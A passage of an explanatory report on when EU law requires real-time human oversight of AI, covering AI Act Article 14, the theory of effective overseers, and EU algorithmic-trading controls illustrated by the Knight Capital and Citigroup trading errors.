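# Real-time human oversight of AI in the European Union: when it is required and how sector rules can set its frequency, scope and human involvement

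## What human oversight is and what real time means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that assigned people monitor an AI system and can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Their work varies widely. At a trading firm, someone watches an algorithm that sends orders to a stock exchange, and has seconds to act but may prevent a loss altogether. EU rules require the firm's monitoring software to raise an alert within five seconds, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires the firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. At a bank, an auditor checks last month's automated credit decisions for mistakes. The auditor has hours to do this, but the applicants received their answers weeks ago, so the findings will mostly help future applicants.

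The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both jobs as oversight. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers measures during and after a system's operation.

The main EU law on human oversight of AI is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as tools that score borrowers or sort job applicants. It divides the duties between providers and deployers. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, a bank that runs it on customers is a deployer, and a bank that builds and uses its own software is both.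 Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty applies only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

### Frequency, scope and human involvement

Anyone who sets up oversight has three things to decide. The first is frequency, or how often oversight takes place. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three options: continuous, scheduled, or conditional on an event. The trading desk monitors continuously, and the auditor works to a monthly schedule. A bank might start a review whenever the share of refusals jumps.

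Scope is what the overseers look at, which can be every output, a sample, only flagged cases, or the system's overall performance. For audits, the EDPS suggests sampling at a fixed rate, such as 10% of decision logs, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In a lending system, an auditor who reads only refusals will miss loans that were wrongly approved.

Human involvement covers who takes part, how many people are involved, their competence, and their power to decide or stop. The same checklist recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, that operators have a maximum workload per shift, and that they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Adding people does not automatically improve oversight, however. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case with two designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave the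 responsibility to the other.

A bank could have one clerk review every decision once a month, or three specialists review a tenth of the decisions before they go out. A rule that requires "continuous" oversight sets the frequency but leaves open how many decisions to review and who reviews them. In practice, these choices all draw on the same working hours. A reviewer with 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Reviewing a 10% sample instead allows almost five minutes per case but leaves 900 cases unreviewed.

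### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the literature describes human involvement by saying that the human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". "Human in the loop" can refer to very different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where an operator prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's feedback trains the model.

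Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test of whether the process can still produce its result without the person. If it cannot, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it can, but the person could prevent, change or override the result, the person is on the loop and works like a switch.

An older scale of automation shows why the difference matters. At level 5, the computer acts if a human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. These levels are one small step apart on the scale, but if the human falls asleep, the computer acts only at level 6.

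A person's role can differ between processes in the same system. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct as it happens, so people can influence it only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

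Baum and Laux argue that requiring a human to approve every decision does not always protect better than having a human monitor the system and intervene when needed. A person who must click "approve" on every decision is a necessary part of the process, but oversees nothing if they click without judgement. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risk substantially. They conclude that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. The same person may also hold an in-the-loop role, but they are then checking a process they help to run.

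EU law does not fully fit that conclusion. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, *Article 14* forbids the deployer to act on a match unless two people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions. This gate is an oversight measure under the Act. Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's terms, so this does not strictly contradict them. It is safer to conclude that approval counts as oversight when the person approving has the time, information and independence to refuse.

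Guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), defines the terms differently again. "In the loop" means that a person intervenes in every action, and "on the loop" means that a person reviews the result afterwards and can reverse it. AESIA advises against "on the loop" oversight for high-risk systems. For Baum and Laux, the standard case of "on the loop" is a person who watches a live system and can stop it, which fits neither of AESIA's definitions well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It also lists how each arrangement tends to fail: approval becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people monitoring a live system become less vigilant over time, and aggregate review catches harm to individuals late. A sector rule that used only the labels would leave companies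 unsure what the person has to do.

### What counts as real time

Real-time oversight is monitoring while the system operates, early enough to stop or change an output before it causes harm. Baum and Laux count oversight as real-time if a person can intervene before the output takes effect. This definition sets no fixed time limit, so a bank that holds its credit decisions until Friday and releases them after a review has real-time oversight, even if applicants wait for days. On a trading desk, ten seconds may be too slow, because the firm can cancel only unexecuted orders. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) makes the same distinction and calls the period before an output takes effect the "critical window" for preventing harm.

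After that window closes, only retrospective review is possible. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read the records of students' conversations with an AI system and comment on its answers. The students have already received those answers, but the tutors can still improve later ones.

The timing of oversight matters more when the result is hard to undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review is not enough on its own where an action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending an email to a third party and executing a financial transaction. A wrongful refusal of credit is only partly reversible, because the bank can change its decision but the applicant may already have lost the house they wanted to buy.

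People can also control the system by setting limits on what it may do before it runs. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. It differs from ordinary design because the people responsible keep inspecting how the system behaves and can revise the limits.

In the AI Act's term "real-time remote biometric identification", "real-time" describes how quickly the system identifies people. Under Article 3, such a system captures biometric data, compares them and identifies a person without significant delay. Recital 17 contrasts this live or near-live use with "post" systems, which work on previously recorded footage. Neither term determines when a human reviews the result. Police could run face recognition on a live video feed and audit the matches a month later. They could also search old footage and have an officer check every match before anyone acts on it, which would be real-time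 oversight of a "post" system.

### Three layers and a cycle

The trader and the auditor could work for the same company, and Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs several such roles at once. They distinguish at least three layers, which they illustrate with radiology. In the real-time layer, people halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and change the system or how an organisation uses it. For example, a developer might notice that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrain it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital officer orders retraining based on patient reports.

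The boundaries between the layers are less clear than their names suggest. The framework describes compliance oversight, too, as monitoring "in real-time", although an officer who works from patient reports is surely reviewing past events. The layers differ mostly in what the people in them can change.

Real-time overseers and auditors also detect different problems. A loan officer who checks a single refusal can tell whether the system misread the applicant's income. But it takes hundreds of decisions to show whether the system refuses women more often than men with the same finances. An auditor is better placed to find this kind of harm than a real-time overseer, however quickly the overseer works.

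Oversight in each layer follows the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For example, a radiologist monitoring software that looks for bleeding in brain scans notices a false alarm, judges whether the error endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. In the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer follows trends on a dashboard and considers what the pattern of errors means for treatment. A governance committee may then limit the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. Each intervention changes what is being monitored, so monitoring starts again. A radiologist who spots a problem too big to fix case by case can pass it to the systemic layer.

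Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it exposed gaps in responsibility that people might otherwise have missed. This is evidence that the framework is usable, but they did not measure whether organisations that adopt it catch more errors.

### What makes an overseer effective

A company can have people at every layer of oversight and still gain no benefit from them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that an overseer must meet.

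- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider.
- **Epistemic access**, or access to knowledge. The overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
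- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does boredom: if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. Malice is the obvious failure, but a conflict of roles is probably more common, as with a hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and pick only the seemingly best candidates.

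Real failures fit the list quite well. According to the EDPS, Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so, which took away their causal power. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were responsible for reviewing automated notices that demanded repayment of welfare benefits. Management gave staff the wrong intentions by setting targets that rewarded the number of notices, and many employees passed the notices on without a proper review.

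Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, the Polish adviser whose manager forbade overrides was not responsible for the algorithm's mistakes, whatever the job description said. The account's weakness is its vagueness. How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the context, and the paper deliberately leaves the threshold open, but a regulator or a court has to set one.

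Time pressure makes several conditions harder to meet at once. An overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand the situation, and one with a split second may be unable to press the button. The conditions are therefore hardest to meet in real-time oversight, the only kind that can prevent the harm in the case at hand.

Even an overseer with enough time may fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational to turn to other tasks when the machine is nearly always right. After a long run without bad consequences, carelessness becomes a habit. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy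 fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

The AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Sterz and colleagues discuss a stronger remedy than awareness, which is to make people think about the case for a while before they decide, or to show them the AI's answer only after they have reached their own. The evidence suggests that forcing people to think first partly works, although they like the system less for it. Because it takes time, a bank could use it when reviewing a loan file, but a trader watching live orders could not.

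## The AI Act: does Article 14 require oversight in real time?

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can monitor, override and stop while the systems are in use. Real-time oversight therefore has to be possible, although the article does not use the words "real time". People generally do not have to watch a system continuously or approve each output before it takes effect. How closely they must supervise it depends on the risk, and providers and deployers have to work that out with little official guidance so far.

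The EU has postponed these duties. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and a year later for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An amending regulation, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of Articles 12 to 14 and 26, but it lets the Commission limit some requirements for products whose own sector law protects people equally well.

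According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. A private bank could therefore keep using an old, unchanged credit-scoring tool after December 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

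### What a system must allow

Under Article 14(1), people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This phrase could refer to a short period or a long one. Suppose a company uses a tool every Monday morning for three years to sort job applications. If the period covers only the time when the tool is processing applications, oversight has to be possible on Monday mornings. If it covers all three years, a quarterly audit also takes place while the system is in use.

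Baum and Laux call the shorter period, when the system is processing inputs and producing outputs, "deployer runtime". They call the longer one, from first deployment until the system is retired, "provider runtime". Weekly audits fall within provider runtime but outside deployer runtime. Baum and Laux do not apply the distinction to this phrase in Article 14, but whether weekly audits could satisfy it depends on which period it means. The Commission's online service desk summarises Article 14 as requiring oversight of systems "during their operation", which suggests the shorter period. However, the summary is only an aid to readers, and the Act's own wording is looser.

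Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The word "prevent" favours real-time oversight, but a later audit may be enough to "minimise" risks.

Article 14(3) comes closest to a rule on frequency. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that suggests a shortlist to a recruiter who reads every application has little autonomy. If the same tool sends rejection letters overnight, its mistakes reach applicants before anyone has seen them, so it needs closer oversight. The Act gives no formula for weighing the three factors, and a provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a person needs to check every letter or only a sample.

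The same paragraph allows two types of oversight measure, and a provider may use either or both. The provider can build a measure into the system, for example by locking each rejection until a recruiter has opened the file. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a daily review of rejected candidates.

*Article 14*(4) then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

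- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it properly, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

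An auditor can use the first three abilities as well as someone watching a live system can. The fourth can be used before or after an output takes effect, because a recruiter can disregard a recommended rejection or reverse an actual one. The stop function, by contrast, is useful only while the system is running and does nothing for applicants the tool has already rejected. The safe state also has to suit the system, because halting a tool that sorts applications leaves a queue, but an industrial robot halted halfway through a lift could drop its load on someone.

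All five abilities are qualified by the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", so even the stop function is not required in every case. However, a provider that sold a high-risk system with no means of interrupting it, and offered only an audit afterwards, would have to explain why stopping it was inappropriate. That might be possible for a tool whose outputs are easy to undo, but it would be difficult for one that sends rejections or refuses loans. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene" to avoid negative consequences. This suggests that overseers can use their judgement, but must be able to intervene early enough to prevent those consequences.

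### Duties before, during and after use

Article 14 mostly regulates design. A provider can comply by selling a system that people are able to oversee, even if a customer then fails to oversee it. Other articles govern how people use the oversight features.

| Provision | Who acts | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Makes monitoring, overriding and stopping possible | Before sale, for use during operation |
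| Article 13 | Provider | Describes the oversight measures in the instructions for use | Before use |
| Article 27 | Some deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight | Before first use, with updates |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Assigns overseers and monitors operation | During use |
| Article 12 | Provider | Makes the system record events automatically | Recording during use, reading mostly afterwards |
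| Article 72 | Provider | Collects and analyses data on performance | Throughout the system's life, mostly after outputs take effect |

Article 26 is the most important of these for timing. It requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments did not change this requirement, although they softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy so that companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation based on the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

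The Act does not say how often a deployer must "monitor" a system. The deployer has to look to the instructions for use, where Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures. Those instructions may not specify how often oversight should happen, because Article 13 requires them to give a frequency only for any necessary maintenance. A provider could tell a company to update its recruitment software every month and say only that "a qualified person should review outputs regularly".

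The deployer also remains free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's measures. This makes sense because a provider cannot know how many recruiters each customer employs. For banks and other financial institutions, Article 26 treats the monitoring duty as met if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law. So the AI Act already relies on sector law to define what monitoring involves in finance.

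A system's records under Article 12 can support both live monitoring and later review. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. But a log does not prove that oversight was effective. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to support oversight, because a reader cannot tell from it what the event meant or how it relates to the question at issue. For example, an entry that the tool rejected application 4,117 at 02:14 does not show whether anyone could have understood the reason or stopped the letter. The paper claims only that better records can serve as evidence. Keeping them does not fulfil the duties in Articles 14 and 26.

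Post-market monitoring under Article 72 mainly takes place after a decision has affected someone. Providers must gather performance data throughout the system's life, partly from deployers, and check that the system still complies with the Act. A provider might find that its tool rejects older applicants more often at forty companies, but by then the companies have already told those applicants their decisions.

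Before any of this, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. They have to state how often they intend to use the system and how they will implement human oversight. A careful deployer could also state how often oversight will take place, but Article 27 does not explicitly require this.

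On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for this assessment, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers must complete the assessment before they deploy the system and update it if they consider that any of the required information has changed. From 2 December 2027 they will also have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A deployer that moves from checking every rejection to checking one in ten would presumably have to update its description of oversight, and the authority would then at least have the original plan to compare it with.

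### Must a person be watching, or only able to override?

Baum and Laux read "effectively overseen" as requiring a person who is prepared and well placed to monitor and intervene. They contrast this with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". They argue that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a person was present in the decision chain, while Article 14 depends on whether that person's oversight was effective. A clerk who approves every loan refusal unread could therefore be enough to avoid Article 22's restriction but not to satisfy Article 14.

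This reading allows some flexibility in timing, because Baum and Laux also recognise periodic review and limits set in advance as ways of being "on the loop". Either may count as oversight if the person meets their definition of an overseer.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that limits set in advance can fit Article 14, and matches its design proposals to the measures in Article 14(4). It is unclear who should set and revise these limits, because providers must design for oversight but deployers choose the overseers under Article 26(2). The paper also argues that if reacting to outputs is not effective enough on its own, the requirement that oversight be effective would oblige providers to design for advance limits too. This duty would add to real-time oversight, and the stop function would remain in the text of Article 14.

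Bauer (2026) gives a less demanding reading in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper mainly about how far courts will enforce penalty clauses in contracts. On this reading, Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. The wording of Article 14(4) supports this, because it lists things people must be *able* to do. But one of those things is to monitor the system properly, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to monitor it. If a recruitment tool sends letters on Friday night and the only person with override rights comes back on Monday, the power to override does little for the applicants. Baum and Laux's reading fits the whole text better, although Bauer is right that the article does not require a human to be constantly present.

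Bauer argues more persuasively that the duty is hard to check. An inspector can see that a company assigned someone and trained them, but cannot easily see whether that person would notice a bad output. Bauer cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study shows why a right to disagree with a system is weak evidence that people will use it when they should, although it did not test compliance with the AI Act.

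An override also has to come in time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a forum that the Commission hosts, a commenter points out that the powers to override and to stop depend on having time to intervene. The commenter adds that most current tools can show that someone recorded an override, but far fewer can show that the decision was still reversible when it happened. This is one person's view, but the point is sound. If a bank's log shows an override at 10:05 and the customer received the refusal at 10:01, the bank corrected the mistake too late to prevent it.

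Giving someone only nominal power may even make matters worse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* discusses a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. If a company appoints one night-shift supervisor for thousands of decisions, it can hold that person responsible for failures, but it has probably not reduced the risk.

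### Is real-time intervention oversight or control?

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw the boundary between control and oversight differently. They reserve "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use that aim to prevent failures, and use "oversight" for review after the fact or for management and governance. Under these definitions, a recruiter who blocks a mistaken rejection before it goes out is exercising control. Oversight would include an auditor finding the error later or a board deciding how much error to tolerate.

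Article 14 uses "oversight" more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do. In their sense of the word, the article would require only retrospective review and good governance, but it also includes a stop button, and a large part of what it requires is control by their definitions. They are proposing clearer terms more than interpreting the article, and they complain that rules such as the AI Act risk writing vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight into law.

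Their boundary between oversight and control is also less firm than their definitions suggest. They say that preventative forms of oversight, such as alerting a person to an anomaly so that the person can step in, ultimately need control to work. In another example, workers inspect the goods that come off an automated production line. The inspection is oversight if the line alone counts as the system, but part of the system's control if the line and the inspectors count as one system, even though the workers do the same job in both cases. A legal duty that depended on this choice would be easy to avoid by defining the system differently.

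The distinction is still useful for finding gaps. Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge what is acceptable at that moment. For a system as fast as a fuel injector pump, only advance limits are realistic. A company that claims real-time human oversight of a very fast system should therefore be able to say what the human does in the time available. If the human does nothing in that time, the protection comes from the limits, and the company should test them.

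### Must oversight cover every action, or only the system as a whole?

Readings of Article 14 differ on the scope of oversight as well as on when people must be able to act. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal site In Principle, contrasts monitoring a specific automated process with keeping general control over the system as a whole. Its example is AI that decides on pay rises. Under general control, nobody analyses the individual decisions, but someone makes sure that the results stay within a defined level of parity.

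Aggregate review of that kind would catch a pay gap between men and women. But it alone seems insufficient for Article 14, which gives overseers the power to override the system "in any particular situation". If the system miscalculates one employee's pay rise, that is a particular situation, and the company's average may not reveal the error.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the same Commission-hosted forum, takes the opposite view for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. A series of individually harmless steps can still lose money or leak data, even if the model passed every test before deployment. The post concludes that the oversight duty applies to agents only "at the granularity of the action". It does not state the Commission's view, and it applies Article 14 to deployers, although it is addressed to providers.

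The argument about risk is a good one, but it goes too far as a reading of the law. Article 14's only rule for individual outputs covers remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. If the general rule already required a check on every output, lawmakers would have needed to add only the second person, but they added the whole verification step. The requirement that measures be commensurate with risk also suggests that an agent that opens a calendar should not be treated in the same way as one that transfers money.

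*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the same agent may need retrospective review, real-time intervention and continuous monitoring, with prompts for confirmation before high-impact actions. Because holding a single action could stop the whole task and tempt organisations to reduce oversight, the paper suggests letting the agent continue with steps that do not depend on the held action. The text of Article 14 supports this combination better than checking every action or reviewing only averages, since the risk of each action can determine how closely a person examines it.

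### What the Commission has settled

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so a company cannot avoid high-risk status by putting a person in the process. The provider has a duty to provide for human oversight because the system is high-risk. A tool for selecting job applicants, for example, is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application and can overrule every recommendation.

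The one limited exception is that a provider can exempt a system that does only a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, or improves something a person has already finished, provided that it does not profile people. How people take part may help to show that the task is that limited. For example, a program that corrects the spelling in a recruiter's finished assessment might qualify, but a program that writes the assessment would not qualify just because a person must approve the result.

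Under the draft, even a human reviewer with full powers does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Bauer's summary mentions only a reviewer who cannot overturn the output, which could suggest that one who can overturn it does change the classification.

Where several AI systems together influence an individual decision, the European Commission would classify them as one system, including agents that work through linked actions. A provider could not, for example, split a recruitment agent into ten modest tools and call each of them harmless. Oversight of the whole chain would have to meet Article 14, but the classification does not determine whether each of the ten steps must be overseen separately.

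None of this is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also leaves the timing of oversight to later guidelines on the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, which the Commission does not appear to have published by early December 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists another Commission draft, on reporting serious incidents. These drafts and the template for impact assessments deal with what happens before a system is used and after something has gone wrong. The period in between, when a person might still prevent the harm, has the least official explanation.

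Technical standards could fill the gap, because a system that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on how providers manage quality. The standard meant to cover human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft when AESIA revised its guidance on Article 14 in December 2025.

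Researchers who try to turn Article 14 into something a company can follow keep facing the question of when human oversight should take place. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for recruitment systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It includes the question of which stages have human oversight, for instance each critical step or only the end, and leaves the answer to the company. The choice makes a considerable difference when a system reads applications, scores them and then rejects people, because a recruiter who checks only the final list may never learn that the software misread a foreign degree in the first step.

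Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider it unclear how often organisations should evaluate the oversight process itself (*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*). In January, a bank might test whether its reviewers catch wrong refusals and find that they do. If the provider updates the model in March and half the reviewers leave in June, the January result is weak evidence that oversight still works in July. Even a company that oversees every decision in real time needs some schedule for checking that the oversight works.

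These papers leave the timing open but do not propose that each sector set it. The EDPS comes somewhat closer when it warns that rules built on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave the duties of providers and deployers unclear. The case for sector rules on frequency, scope and human involvement is still mostly implicit in complaints like this. The practical reason for such rules is that "commensurate" oversight cannot mean the same number of seconds, cases or reviewers for a trading algorithm as for a recruitment tool, and Article 14 gives no numbers for either.

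## Algorithmic trading: continuous monitoring by people and machines

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which has applied since 3 January 2018, requires investment firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time whenever they are sending orders. Two separate groups of people must do the monitoring, and their software must alert them to a problem within five seconds. The regulation specifies much of what Article 14 of the AI Act leaves open about frequency, scope and human involvement.

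The regulation supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. A firm cannot avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order. As ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains, the computer has still set the parameters. (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets regulator.)

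These duties apply to trading algorithms whether or not they use AI. They cover a neural network that places orders and a simple rule that sells a share when its price drops by 2%. Algorithmic trading is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although credit scoring is. Unless the list changes, Article 14 will not apply to trading algorithms even after December 2027. ESMA notes that the list is reviewed every year.

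### What machines do and what people do

| Step | Who or what acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders (Article 15) | A machine blocks the order | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| Alerts (Article 16) | A machine warns staff | Within five seconds of the event |
| Monitoring (Article 16) | The trader in charge and an independent risk function | Continuously while the firm sends orders |
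| Kill function (Article 12) | A person triggers it and a machine cancels the orders | Immediately |
| Checks after the trade (Article 17) | Machines calculate exposure; the trader and the risk function monitor it | Continuously |
| Search for market manipulation (Article 13) | A machine flags suspicious trades and staff investigate | Alerts by the next trading day |
| Self-assessment (Article 9) | Risk managers, auditors and senior management | Once a year |

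Before a firm launches a trading algorithm, a person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also limit in advance how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, how large its orders and positions can become, and how many exchanges it uses.

Once the algorithm is running, every order has to pass automatic checks on its price, value and size. If a share trades at €100 and the algorithm offers to sell it for €3, the software should block the order without human review. There is also a cap on how often a strategy can repeat. When it reaches the cap, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

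Both the trader in charge and an independent function monitor live trading. The trader knows what the algorithm is supposed to do, but may be reluctant to stop a profitable strategy. The independent function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department lacks the powers to challenge them. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

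According to a companion regulation for exchanges, alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technology allows and must arrive within five seconds to be effective. This limit applies only to the software. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert. The preamble qualifies this by referring to a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. Without a fixed limit for staff, it is harder to say whether a trader who takes six minutes to react has broken the rule.

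If something goes wrong, the kill function lets the firm cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, since abruptly withdrawing a large trader's orders could move prices.

The later checks are for problems that a single order would not reveal. Firms continuously calculate how much they could lose on their positions. They also compare their records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if the exchanges and brokers supply the data that quickly. Firms can leave the search for manipulation until the next day because it depends on patterns across many orders, and staff need time to sort real abuse from false alarms. The annual self-assessment covers the algorithms and the controls on them, and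 includes stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Two failures illustrate why automatic limits should be combined with people. The first happened in the United States, before the EU regulation existed. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

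Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained an old function that split customers' orders into smaller ones. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped the function once an order was filled. So when 212 customer orders activated the function, the server kept sending smaller orders long after it had filled the original ones. These orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 per second.

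People had several chances to intervene. Between 8:01 and when the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees noticed large positions building in one account. But their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not show the account's $2 million limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders.

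Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the problem while the orders continued. The team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the US market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. According to the SEC's order, a simple second check of the installation or treating the emails as alerts could have prevented the incident.

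An alert within five seconds would have been better than an unread email, but at Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades would have gone through before anyone had started to read it. An automatic stop linked to the $2 million limit would have taken effect much sooner. Instead, Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold.

### Citigroup, May 2022

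Citigroup's London trading firm had far more automatic controls than Knight, as well as two teams responsible for real-time monitoring. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, one of its traders wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. As the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) recounts, this created a set of 349 orders worth $444 billion. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates financial markets in the UK.)

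The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus 1. The field the trader looked at showed minus 58 million, which was close enough to the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

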